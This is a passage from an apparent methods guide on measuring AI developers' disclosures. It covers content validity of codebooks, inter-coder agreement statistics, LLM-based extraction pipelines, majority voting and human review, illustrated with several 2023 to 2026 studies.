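The named institute scores higher than the two laboratories on the ES-Trace questions, ties with them on the yes-or-no code, and probably scores lower on SaferAI's levels, because its passage gives fewer details about the testing. On any scale without a rule about who counts as an outsider, coders can disagree about the contract chemists, and on the ES-Trace questions that disagreement changes the score by three points out of five. More levels preserve more information but also make some disagreements larger. A scorer who needs levels should build them from yes-or-no questions, so that coders don't have to choose between words like "limited" and "decent".

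### Checking that the fields cover the construct

The set of fields can be wrong even when each entry is clear. Content validity is the degree to which the fields cover the construct and nothing else. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish between the broad idea people attach to a word, the specific definition researchers adopt, the indicators and the scores. To assess content validity, researchers compare the indicators with the adopted definition and look for missing key elements and elements that do not belong.

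*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) extends this approach to AI. Researchers begin by filling in a template: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For the worked entry, they could measure the share of system cards that report outside evaluation before release, among all cards published in 2026 by a given list of developers. Researchers can revise the definition if they find a problem in a later step, as the contract chemists did with "outside". The framework does not include instructions for carrying out these steps, so scorers need their own procedure.

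One workable method is to make a grid with a row for each part of the definition and place every field in a row. An empty row is an omission, a field that fits nowhere probably doesn't belong, and a crowded row may have too much influence on the total. For a construct called "quality of outside scrutiny", the rows might be the testers' independence, their access to the model, the risks they examined, the timing, the results and the company's response. The worked entry fills only the timing row and touches on independence, so a scorer who used it alone would have to give the construct a narrower name.

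People with different expertise should fill in the grid separately. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends inviting people with diverse perspectives to stress-test definitions, and warns that combining several tests into one result can hide the failures of individual items. It is therefore better to check the grid before calculating a total.

The source of the rows also affects what gets scored. Stelling and colleagues took theirs from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which led them to include the identification of unknown risks, on which every company scored near zero. Someone who built the list from what AI companies already write about might have missed this gap. Wan and colleagues partly adapted their fields to what companies could supply, for example by asking only for the five largest sources of each type of data.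 This makes companies more likely to answer, but the score doesn't cover smaller sources.

Critiques of the documents are another place to look for missing rows. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument in its own right. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, the company used test results and other evidence to assign each model an AI Safety Level, which stands for a catastrophic risk that nobody can observe directly. Kasirzadeh identifies six problems with this kind of measurement, and each one suggests a question for a codebook:

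| Problem in the framework | Possible field |
|---|---|
| It considers models one at a time | Does the company assess risks from several models acting together? |
| It counts only harm "directly caused" by a model | Does the company cover indirect causes? |
| The highest safety levels have no definition | Does the company define every level it uses? |
| The numbers that define a catastrophe have no justification | Does the company explain its thresholds? |
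| Red-teaming cannot rule out every danger | Does the company use other kinds of evidence as well? |
| Nobody answers for a model placed at too low a level | Does the company say who is accountable for a wrong classification? |

The fourth row shows how a codebook can fail to capture a critique. Anthropic defined catastrophe partly as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A coder asked whether the framework contains a quantitative threshold would enter "yes", but Kasirzadeh's objection is that the company did not justify the numbers.

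Not every score needs all six fields. Kasirzadeh examines whether frameworks measure risk well, which is different from how strongly a company commits to them. A score for strength of commitment should leave out the field on explaining thresholds, because a company can commit firmly to a threshold it has never explained. But a score for the adequacy of risk management needs that field, or a company could score well with an arbitrary threshold.

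## Measuring agreement between human coders

Two people using a good codebook should assign the same codes without talking to each other. To test this, a scorer has both code the same documents separately and compares the results. The comparison measures reliability, not validity, because both coders can make the same mistake.

### Running the comparison

Coders need training before their agreement is measured. They read the codebook, code a few practice documents and discuss every difference, and the scorer adds what they decide to the codebook as new rules. The reliability figures should exclude the practice documents, because the coders have already discussed them.

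The coders then work alone on a fresh sample, using the same saved versions of the documents. They record the passage that supports each code. The scorer locks both sets of codes and calculates agreement before anyone discusses them. Afterward, the coders settle their differences, a step called adjudication.

The recorded passages show why two coders disagreed. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that disagreements generally arose because one researcher had overlooked relevant information or because the two had interpreted a scoring rule differently. Coders can easily settle the first kind of disagreement by pointing to the overlooked passage, but the second kind requires another rule in the codebook.

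If coding everything twice is impractical, double-coding a random sample is usually enough, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of agreement. If two coders agree on 45 of 50 codes, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate runs from about 79% to 96%. The correct interval is wider if the 50 codes come from only a few documents, because one confusing document can produce several disagreements.

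Coders who wrote the codebook share unwritten assumptions about what it means, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well a stranger could apply it. Members of the research team did the scoring for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future editions might use independent scorers to make the results more reproducible.

### The main statistics

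The agreement rate is the share of items to which both coders gave the same code. It's easy to understand, but it includes agreement that would have happened by chance. Two coders who each said "no" to 90% of documents at random would agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement rate and Pe is the rate expected by chance, then:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

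To calculate Pe for a yes-or-no field, the scorer multiplies the two coders' shares of "yes", multiplies their shares of "no", and adds the two products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is suitable when two coders both code every item and the codes have no order.

Ordered scales need a statistic that treats a near miss as better than a wide one. Weighted kappa assigns a penalty to each possible pair of codes:

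weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the distance between the two levels or the square of that distance. On a scale from 0 to 3, a three-point disagreement counts three times as much as a one-point disagreement under the first rule and nine times as much under the second. Scorers should choose the rule before they see the data, because the choice can change the result considerably.

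Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between codes different coders gave the same item. De is the average distance between any two codes in the data set, whichever items they belong to. Alpha works with any number of coders, missing codes, and ordered or unordered scales, so it's the better choice when different pairs of people code different documents.

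The table shows two invented fields, each coded by two people for the same 100 documents. Many developers make the first disclosure and few make the second.

| | Common disclosure | Rare disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders credit it | 30 | 2 |
| Only the first coder does | 10 | 8 |
| Only the second coder does | 5 | 7 |
| Neither does | 55 | 83 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.13 |
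| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

For the common disclosure, the first coder says "yes" to 40% of documents and the second to 35%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.53, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68. For the rare disclosure, chance agreement is 0.83, so 85% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

### When almost every code is the same

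Disclosure fields are often as lopsided as the second one in the table, because there are many things that hardly any developer discloses. Coders can then have a high agreement rate but a low kappa or alpha.

Coders can agree on a high percentage of rows and still have a low alpha, as happened in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of whether AI developers announce changes to their safety frameworks. Language models that could not see the existing codes recoded 249 rows on which earlier coding had disagreed. They matched Zhu's codes on whether a change was material 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43. On what had happened to each commitment, such as whether the developer had weakened or removed it, they matched 83% of the time, but alpha was 0.78. The alphas differ because about 93% of the rows were material, so coders would usually agree on that question whatever they read, whereas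 the codes for the second question were spread across six possible answers.

Some statisticians regard this as a flaw in kappa, since coders who agree on 93% of items don't seem unreliable. Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1 in 2008. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no field, that estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" codes across the two coders. Gwet assumes that coders guess only on difficult items, so a lopsided field does not by itself mean that most of their agreement was luck.

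AC1 is much more stable than kappa on skewed fields, but that stability can mislead. In the table's rare field, the coders credited 17 documents between them and agreed on only two of them, yet AC1 is 0.82. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as the codes become more lopsided, even though two people who guess "no" most of the time will agree by chance more often. AC1 also runs higher than kappa on such data, so the usual thresholds for kappa are unsuitable for it.

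I would not use AC1 alone for a field meant to find rare disclosures. Publishing the four counts and calculating agreement on "yes" separately is more informative. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of documents both coders credited, divided by the total number of credits they gave. It is 80% for the common disclosure and 21% for the rare one. The same calculation for "no" gives 88% and 92%. These figures show that the coders of the rare field can recognize a document with nothing in it but cannot agree on what counts as a disclosure. If the sample has too few positive cases to measure agreement on "yes", the scorer can add documents that are likely to contain the disclosure and report their results separately.

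### Agreement in the Transparency Index

The Index is a useful case because its team scored every field twice in all three editions. The 2023 report includes a kappa, and the average scores allow a rough estimate for the other years.

| Edition | Codes compared | Disagreements | Agreement rate | Published kappa | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
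| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | – | 0.70 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | – | 0.75 to 0.78 |

The estimates assume that both coders awarded points at the rate of the average score. In 2023 the average was 37 out of 100, so chance agreement was about 0.37² + 0.63² = 0.53, and the estimated kappa is 0.68, very close to the published figure. For 2025, the final average of 40.69 gives a kappa of 0.78. But Wan and colleagues measured agreement before companies responded to their scores, when the average was about 31. That average gives a kappa of 0.75, which is probably more accurate.

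People label such numbers differently. The 2023 report calls 0.67 "substantial", following Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Zhu applies Krippendorff's standard, which requires an alpha of at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Both the published kappa and the estimates pool all 100 fields, which may make the coders look better at telling companies apart than they are. In 2023, no company earned a point on 18 of the fields, and all ten earned the points for disclosing their model's input and output types. Coders can agree on such fields without much skill. On the 65 fields about how companies build their models and about the models themselves, someone who read no documents and gave every company the most common code for each field would match 79% of the published codes.

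Calculating chance agreement separately for each of these 65 fields raises it from 53% to about 71% and lowers kappa to about 0.5. This estimate assumes that coders disagreed as often on these fields as on the rest. The lower kappa is more relevant to a ranking, because a ranking compares companies on the same fields. Knowing that companies disclose wages less often than input types does not help to place one company above another.

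The three editions also give some evidence about what improves agreement. Between 2023 and 2024 the team kept the same fields but replaced its own web searches with reports from the companies, and agreement hardly changed. In 2025 it rewrote most of the fields, made several of them stricter and more specific, and agreement rose by four percentage points. This suggests that clearer fields improved agreement more than company reports did. But the companies also changed between editions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

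The later figures also cover less of the work. In 2024 and 2025, two people scored a finished report that had the evidence organized by field. Their agreement measures how consistently they judged that evidence, but not whether two people searching separately would have found the same material.

### Harder judgments

Coders can disagree in more ways when they rate how detailed a disclosure is. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2026) examines how AI developers and outside researchers report on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand or reproduce).

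One person coded most items, with spot checks. Varying pairs of coders independently scored a random sample of 390 items, and the researchers measured their agreement using the version of alpha for ordered scales. Alpha was 0.75 for the 140 items from reports that developers published with their models, and 0.83 for the 250 items from evaluations published later, mostly by outside researchers. The coders gave identical scores to 333 of the 390 items (85.4%) and were within one point of each other on 375.

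The exact agreement rate is almost the same as the Index's in 2023, but it was harder to achieve because coders chose from four codes instead of two. Of the 57 items on which the coders differed, 42 were one point apart, 13 were two points apart and two were three points apart. The 15 larger gaps are about a quarter of the disagreements, but they would account for 43% of the total penalty if it were proportional to distance and 63% if it were proportional to the square of distance, so a scorer with limited time should review those 15 first.

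The overall alpha does not show that coders agreed on every topic. For example, developers scored zero on the treatment of data workers and moderators in 171 of 186 reports. The sample of developers' reports covered 20 models, so it probably included only one or two with anything to grade on that topic.

Reuel and colleagues also tested whether strict or lenient coders could have produced their main result, that developers report in less detail than outside researchers do. The result held after they allowed for differences between coders. Scores varied more with the item than with the coder in five of the seven topics, as one would hope, but not in the other two.

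Rating overall quality requires even more judgment from the coder. For *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of model and dataset cards for testing software that writes such cards. In one task, two experts judged whether the paper, code repository and Hugging Face page in each of 100 sets described the same model or dataset. They agreed on every set.

In another task, two annotators rated the quality of three versions of each of 100 cards from 1 to 5. One version was an unedited draft by a language model, and the other two came from different AI editors. The table shows the average ratings.

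| Version | First annotator | Second annotator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 3.71 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS editor | 4.48 | 3.67 | 0.81 |
| Mistral editor | 4.36 | 3.80 | 0.56 |

The first annotator gave all three versions higher scores than the second did. Both put the unedited draft last by a wide margin, so the finding that editing helps does not depend on the annotator. But they disagreed about which editor was better, and the difference between the editors was small compared with the difference between the annotators.

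The matching task was easier because it had a factual answer that the experts could check by comparing names and descriptions. A quality rating combines accuracy, relevance, usefulness and other considerations, and each person has to decide how much a fault in one of them should lower the rating. Most disclosure fields fall between the two, ranging from "Does the developer name its cloud provider?", which is close to matching, to "Is the account of risk mitigation robust?", which is close to rating quality.

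### From disagreements to totals

Readers usually see a developer's total but not the codes behind it, so they need to know how much disagreements on single fields could change that total. Suppose two coders score a developer on 100 yes-or-no fields and disagree on 10.6% of them, the Index's rate in 2025. Each disagreement raises one coder's total by one point relative to the other's.

If the disagreements are independent and equally likely to go either way, many of them cancel out. The gap between the two totals then averages zero, with a variance of 100 × 0.106 = 10.6 and a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Roughly one company in 20 would therefore have a gap of more than 6.4 points.

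If one coder is stricter in every disagreement, the totals differ by 10.6 points on average. If three-quarters of the disagreements go the same way, the average gap is 5.3 points. The MetaGAI ratings show that such one-sided disagreement is a realistic concern. An agreement rate of 89.4% is possible in all these cases, so scorers should also publish the average signed difference between the two coders' totals.

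Disagreements may not be independent either. Two coders who differ over whether a company-wide policy counts as evidence about a particular model will disagree on every field where the company relies on such a policy. Suppose the 100 fields fall into ten groups of ten, and the coders' differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the gap then rises from 3.3 to about 5.5 points, even though the agreement rate stays the same.

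A coder's strictness affects the ranking mainly when different coders score different companies. A strict coder who scores every company lowers all the totals, usually by similar amounts, so the order changes little. If two coders each score half the companies, a company can drop several places because it was assigned to the stricter coder. Dividing the work by field is safer, because the same pair then codes a given field for every company.

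These calculations apply to the totals before the coders discuss their scores. Discussion should remove some of the error from a final score, but the agreement rate does not show how much.

### Consensus and review

The coders' 100% agreement after adjudication is not evidence of reliability, because the procedure requires them to agree on every item. One coder may have persuaded the other with a better argument, or may have been more senior or more stubborn, and a different pair could have settled the same cases differently. To test the reliability of adjudicated codes, a second pair has to code and adjudicate the same sample without seeing the first pair's results.

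Scorers should also keep the disputed items when they assemble reference codes. Zhang and colleagues tested search software against 276 decisions on which all their human annotators agreed. Such decisions make a clear answer key, but they leave out the ambiguous passages where software is most likely to fail, so the software may do worse on ordinary documents.

Objections from the scored companies can reveal errors that both coders share. These are mostly missed disclosures, because a company has no reason to report a point it didn't deserve. In 2023, eight of the ten companies in the Index contested an average of 8.75 codes each, and their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points.

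Scores reveal less about reliability when one person scores first and others review the result, as in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks. If the reviewers change only 3% of the scores, for example, we can't tell whether the first scorer was very consistent or the reviewers accepted any score that looked defensible.

To measure agreement between coders, SaferAI could give two of its twelve frameworks, chosen at random, to a trained coder who has not seen the published scores. The coder would score both frameworks on the 65 criteria, producing 130 codes. Comparing these with the first scorer's original codes, from before any review, would give a weighted kappa and a first estimate of how much a company's total depends on who scored it.

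## Using language models to extract and score

Coding documents by hand takes a lot of expert time. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who Annotates in NLP?* that coding 41 research papers cost about €6,300 in staff time. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3. At that price, a scorer can cover hundreds of models and repeat the work whenever a developer revises a document. But *AI Transparency Atlas* reports no comparison with human coding, so readers cannot tell how accurate the scores are.

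### The steps of a pipeline

A pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps that turns documents into codes. Few projects use all seven steps below, but each step can add an error that later steps may not remove.

| Step | What happens | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A program or AI agent collects documents about the developer | It misses a document or returns one about another model |
| Passage selection | A program picks out paragraphs relevant to a field | It drops a relevant paragraph that uses unexpected words |
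| Prompt with codebook | The language model receives the text and the codebook entry | The model reads a rule more broadly or narrowly than human coders would |
| Structured answer | The model returns a code, a quotation and a reason in a fixed format | A forced choice hides doubt, or a failed answer becomes a zero |
| Quotation check | A program confirms that the quotation appears in the document | A genuine quotation passes even if it does not support the code |
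| Voting | Several models code the item and the majority wins | An error that most of the models share wins the vote |
| Human review | A person checks some or all of the codes | The reviewer accepts a plausible answer or checks only the positive codes |

Passage selection is easy to overlook because it happens before the language model is used. In *ES-Trace*, the model received full model cards but only parts of technical papers. A program selected the paragraphs that contained keywords for an aspect, plus the paragraph after each one. A paper that described data workers' pay without using any of the keywords would score too low, so the researchers treat their scores for papers as minimums.

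Selecting which text a model reads can also distort comparisons between language models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whole papers, but gave the open-weight models, which have less room for text, only the sections that a text-matching program selected. If an open-weight model did worse, the program's selections may be part of the reason.

Failed answers, like failed searches, count as missing. Ning and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to extract information from market notices and news, and recorded failed extractions separately. Adding only the number of news articles and failures to a price forecast reduced its error by 3.0%. Also adding the better of two sets of extracted features increased the reduction to 3.6%, so most of the apparent benefit of the news came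 from the number of articles. Someone scoring disclosures can similarly check how well the number of documents collected for each developer predicts its score.

### Four kinds of extraction error

A language model coding the field "outside evaluation before release" from the earlier worked entry can make four kinds of error, and each needs a different check.

A model can miss relevant passages. For example, it may return a zero for outside testing that a system card reports in an appendix, because it never received the appendix or overlooked it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that models often stop at the first relevant section, so they instructed the model to keep looking. Checking quotations cannot reveal a missed passage, because a zero usually comes without one.

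**Unsupported claims.** A model can credit a disclosure that the document does not make. If it invented the supporting quotation, a text search will expose the error. *ES-Trace* confirmed that all 2,589 of its model's quotations appeared in the text the model had received. It also rejected quotations from unsuitable places, such as instructions for users or reference lists, which changed only 6 of 1,447 scores. These checks catch crude mistakes, but a model could still cite "We worked with external experts throughout development" as evidence of external testing. That sentence does not say that anyone outside the company tested its model.

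**Wrong model or version.** The quotation is genuine but describes outside testing of an earlier release. The mismatched StarCoder2 emissions in *ES-Trace* are a similar error. The structured answer should include the name and version of the model the passage describes, so that a program or person can compare them with the model being scored.

A language model can mistake discussion of a practice for a report of it. For example, "Independent evaluation is essential before any powerful model is released" expresses an opinion about outside testing but doesn't report any. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, call this meta-discussion. They used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to code about 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, an open-source software organization, assessed projects. A researcher checked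 60 emails that the model had coded as discussing a project's compliance with policy, and found that the model had made meta-discussion errors in 17% of them. In such cases, the writer might be debating whether a rule existed rather than whether the project followed it.

Across the six codes in that study, between 8% and 54% of the credits were wrong. The same model had done well in earlier tests, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00. F1 combines precision, the share of credits that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases the model finds. By design, the test set had a higher share of positive cases than the full collection of emails, which left fewer opportunities for false positives. A disclosure project can make the same mistake by testing its pipeline on unusually informative system cards and then running it on ordinary ones.

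Models newer than GPT-4o would probably make fewer of these errors. But safety frameworks and system cards contain many general statements about why testing matters, so a codebook should still explicitly exclude these statements and give an example of one.

### The Index's search agent

In 2025, Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent's search for company disclosures with a manual search. They built the agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and ran it on the six companies that had not written their own reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For each of the 100 fields, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's official sites and read any PDFs it found. The team searched the same kinds of sources by hand, then judged for each field whether either search had found more relevant information.

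On average, the agent missed information in 8 fields per company, with a range of 4 to 16. It found information that the team had missed in 13 fields, with a range of 8 to 17. The averages differed greatly by subject:

| Subject | Fields | Agent missed information | Agent found extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model, including training data, labor and computing power | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
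| The model itself and its release | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All fields | 100 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the agent was weak on training data because that information tends to be in a few documents, such as model cards, that need close reading. Information about how people use a model is scattered across many pages, so an agent that can run hundreds of searches has an advantage there.

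Language may also have contributed. Across the six companies, the agent missed information in 17 fields about how companies built their models, and 12 of those were for Alibaba or DeepSeek, some of whose documents are not in English. There was also less to find at Midjourney and Mistral, which earned no points on any of the 34 fields.

The team's errors were mostly missed disclosures. The agent missed disclosures too, but it also returned false positives, meaning material that looked relevant but did not answer the question. Recognizing these often took deep knowledge of the subject. The agent's answers were much longer than the team's, which left more room for irrelevant material. The published counts cover missing and extra information but not false positives, so they do not show how much of the agent's output the team had to discard.

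Extra information in 13 fields doesn't necessarily add 13 points, because a passage can be relevant without meeting the standard for a point. The agent proposed a score for every field, but the team used only its evidence and explanations and decided all published scores itself. The comparison also can't reveal disclosures that both the agent and the team missed.

Claude 4 was also the Anthropic model that the Index scored. The agent's results for Anthropic were close to its average, with 9 fields of missing information and 13 of extra information, so they show no obvious sign of favoritism. A scorer can address the risk of favoritism by using a model from a company outside the ranking, or by repeating the search with a second company's model.

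Claude 4 is several generations old, so these numbers probably understate what a current agent can find. Better models should also return fewer false positives, although some will remain where a field's definition is unclear.

### How closely models match people

*ES-Trace* (October 2026) tested a narrower task, in which the language model only scored documents it was given. The model was Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. Two of the researchers, both PhD students, independently scored the same 80 pairs, each consisting of one document and one aspect of ethical sourcing. They then split another 150 pairs between them. Neither saw the model's scores.

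| Comparison | Pairs | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 80 | 79% | 0.87 |
| Model and person | The same 80 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Model and person, weighted to represent all scored pairs | 230 | 76% | 0.83 |

On the 80 shared pairs, the model's weighted kappa with people was 0.08 lower than the people's kappa with each other (calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 lower to 0.02 higher. The researchers correctly report that this difference is not statistically significant, but the interval includes a gap as large as 0.19, which would be substantial. The sample is too small to show that the model codes as well as a person.

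The test also covers single documents, while a developer's published score is the highest that any of its documents earned. This makes false positives more damaging. If the model wrongly gives a high score to 3% of documents, and the errors are independent, a developer with five documents has a 14% chance of receiving at least one undeserved high score. A person should therefore check the passage used to justify each developer's highest score.

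The researchers ran the model on the 230 pairs twice more, and every answer it returned matched the original score. That makes the scores repeatable but not necessarily correct.

Models did worse on a vaguer scale. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) asked five language models to compare policy documents from governments and other organizations. Each model rated from 0 to 5 how similar two documents were on each of 15 topics. Three experts rated two of the document pairs, and the models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average. The experts' published ratings differ from each other by about 0.8 points on average.

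ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the relevant activities from each document, and the experts received those extracts along with AI-written summaries. The study therefore tests only the final rating, not the search for evidence. If ChatGPT-5.2 missed an activity, neither the experts nor the models saw it.

The models were Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B. Stronger models may already do better. Semitsu and colleagues also suspect that the prompt contributed to the gap, because it described the levels with phrases like "partial overlap" and gave no detailed rules or examples. *ES-Trace* built its scale from yes-or-no questions and found much closer agreement. However, it also used a newer model and a different task, so the comparison cannot show how much the questions helped.

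### Evidence from other documents

In a close parallel to disclosure scoring, Kunilovskaya and colleagues coded what research papers report about the people who label data, using 26 fields such as pay, training and language skills. Agreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the adjudicated human codes had an alpha of 0.606, compared with 0.585 among the human coders before adjudication.

The model did about as well as people, but neither figure reaches Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Matching people is a low standard if they struggle to apply a codebook consistently. The test was also easier than the full task, because the researchers dropped 20 of the 61 papers they first selected. They excluded papers in which coders could not agree on the number of labeling tasks, and some complex papers with more than three tasks.

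In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models also matched or outperformed human experts at extracting facts about politicians' careers from curated text. Extracting facts directly from long collections of text in several languages introduced bias, so the researchers first had an AI agent gather the evidence into a short biography.

That approach suits dates and job titles better than safety commitments. A summary can turn "we may pause development" into "the company will pause development", which changes the code. A disclosure pipeline should pass on the original wording.

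Some judgments are harder because the text only implies the answer. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 models on 150 AI-written interviews with imaginary refugees. Several models were as reliable overall as experienced coders, but models varied in how well they recognized needs that speakers expressed indirectly or that did not fit the codebook's categories. Some of the researchers work for KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding, so they have an interest in the result. The team kept the people who produced the human codes separate from those who wrote the prompts.

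Older studies often found much worse performance. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 on extracting information from ten documents about health and urban planning. More than 90% of what the model extracted was correct, but it found less than a quarter of what a human reviewer had found. The researchers deliberately used simple instructions, and models have improved greatly since then, so this result should not guide decisions about current models.

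### When models agree with each other

*Silent Revision* shows why agreement between models is weak evidence that their codes are valid. Zhu used Claude Fable 5.1 to help code 710 commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks, then individually checked 244 of them to produce adjudicated codes. Three more runs of the same model coded all 710 without seeing the earlier codes. Later, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each coded a sample of 50.

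The hardest field recorded whether a developer had announced a change, partly announced it or not mentioned it.

| Coders compared on announcements | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The three Fable 5.1 runs with each other | 0.86 |
| The three runs with the adjudicated codes | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| The three runs with the final codes, after Zhu's revisions | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.79 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 0.59 and 0.60 |

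Agreement between the Fable 5.1 runs was high because they applied the same interpretation of the codebook, but they used "partly announced" much more often than Zhu had. Someone who saw only the 0.86 agreement between runs would not know that the codebook could reasonably be interpreted another way.

Zhu then reexamined the 249 disputed rows and used the blind recoding described earlier as another check. These two steps changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from "not mentioned" to "partly announced". Agreement between the runs and the final codes rose. The models may have exposed real mistakes, or their broader reading may have influenced the final codes. The higher alpha does not show which happened, because Zhu revised the codes in response to the models' disagreements.

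No human coded the material independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis about the results. Zhu calls this the study's most consequential limitation. Without a second person's codes, it is unclear whether the low agreement of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes comes from the models or from a vague rule. The two alphas of about 0.6 also come from only 33 items, and their 95% intervals run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

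Disagreement on single items had less effect on the overall result. The two models coded 52% and 55% of changes in the same sample as not fully announced by developers, compared with 58% under the final codes. The models might be accurate enough for estimating this share across many commitments, but not for accusing a particular company of hiding a particular change.

Anthropic made all the models in the study, and its own framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes used to measure announcements. The study does not show that Claude models treated Anthropic differently. A second coder from another model family would help test whether they did, and an independent human coder would help more.

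### Why majority voting can fail

*AI Transparency Atlas* had three language models apply its three-level scale to each item and used the majority label. Semitsu and colleagues recommend voting or combining models because their five models often disagreed. Voting works well when models make different mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake that most of them share.

Suppose three models each code the same 1,000 yes-or-no fields, and each gets 100 wrong. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, all three get the same 60 fields wrong, and each makes another 40 errors independently. In the third, all three make the same 100 errors.

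| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes from each model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong codes after a majority vote | 28 | 65 | 100 |
| Fields with a split vote | 270 | 115 | 0 |
| Wrong codes left after a person corrects every split vote | 1 | 60 | 100 |

If errors are independent, the chance that exactly two models are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. Together these give 28 errors per 1,000 codes. In the second column, adding a hundred more models with the same weakness would still leave at least 60 errors. Those 60 errors come from unanimous votes, so a reviewer who checks only split votes will miss them.

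Shared errors are likely in the Atlas pipeline because all three models receive the same search results. If the search misses a safety report, each model can correctly classify the text it received as containing no safety evaluation, and the unanimous vote will still be wrong. Running the search again with different queries or another search tool would address this problem better than adding a fourth model.

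Models can also misread a rule in the same way. In Zhu's study, a vote among the three Fable 5.1 runs would usually have confirmed their broad reading of "partly announced". Using models from different companies should make this less likely, but it won't help if the codebook is ambiguous.

With three possible labels, the three models can also each return a different one. The Atlas paper does not specify how its pipeline handles such ties or which models it uses, so nobody can repeat the vote exactly. A scorer should record each model's name, version, prompt and answer, and send three-way splits to a person.

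### Using human review well

A language model can do some of the reviewing. Dunivin and colleagues had GPT-4o reread each passage it had credited, along with its original reason, and look for misread definitions and meta-discussion. This raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.25. The two worst codes improved from 0.52 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.79. At first, the reviewing model tended to reject a credit if any reason for it was bad, so the researchers told it to keep the credit if at least one valid reason remained.

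This second pass covered only positive codes, so it could not recover anything the first pass had missed, and neither can a human who reviews only positives. If a pipeline returns 900 zeros and 100 positive codes, and 3% of the zeros are wrong, it has missed 27 disclosures, and checking all the positive codes would not find any of them.

People should also code a random sample before they see the model's answers, because a reviewer who reads a confident explanation first may accept it too easily. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own audit. The sample should include both positive codes and zeros. For the zeros, the reviewer should search the full documents instead of the passages the pipeline selected.

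Planting errors is a quick way to test the review. Stewart-Evans and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check extracted data that contained 39 deliberate errors, and it caught two. A current model would probably catch more, but a scorer can find out by changing 40 codes, including some from positive to zero, and counting how many the reviewer corrects. The same test works for human reviewers. If they miss most of the planted errors, their approval of the other codes is weak evidence that those codes are correct.

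## Correcting scores for known coding errors

A scorer who has measured how often a language model makes coding errors can estimate what the total would have been without them. Coding more documents does not remove a systematic error.

Correcting for known coding errors can change an estimate substantially. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a model sorted 26,279 passages on AI from US securities filings and labeled 11.6% of them "operational". The researchers coded a sample of 1,000 passages by hand and estimated that the true share was 16.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.0% to 19.0%. The correction also increased the estimated fall in this share between periods, from 9.1 to 12.3 percentage points.

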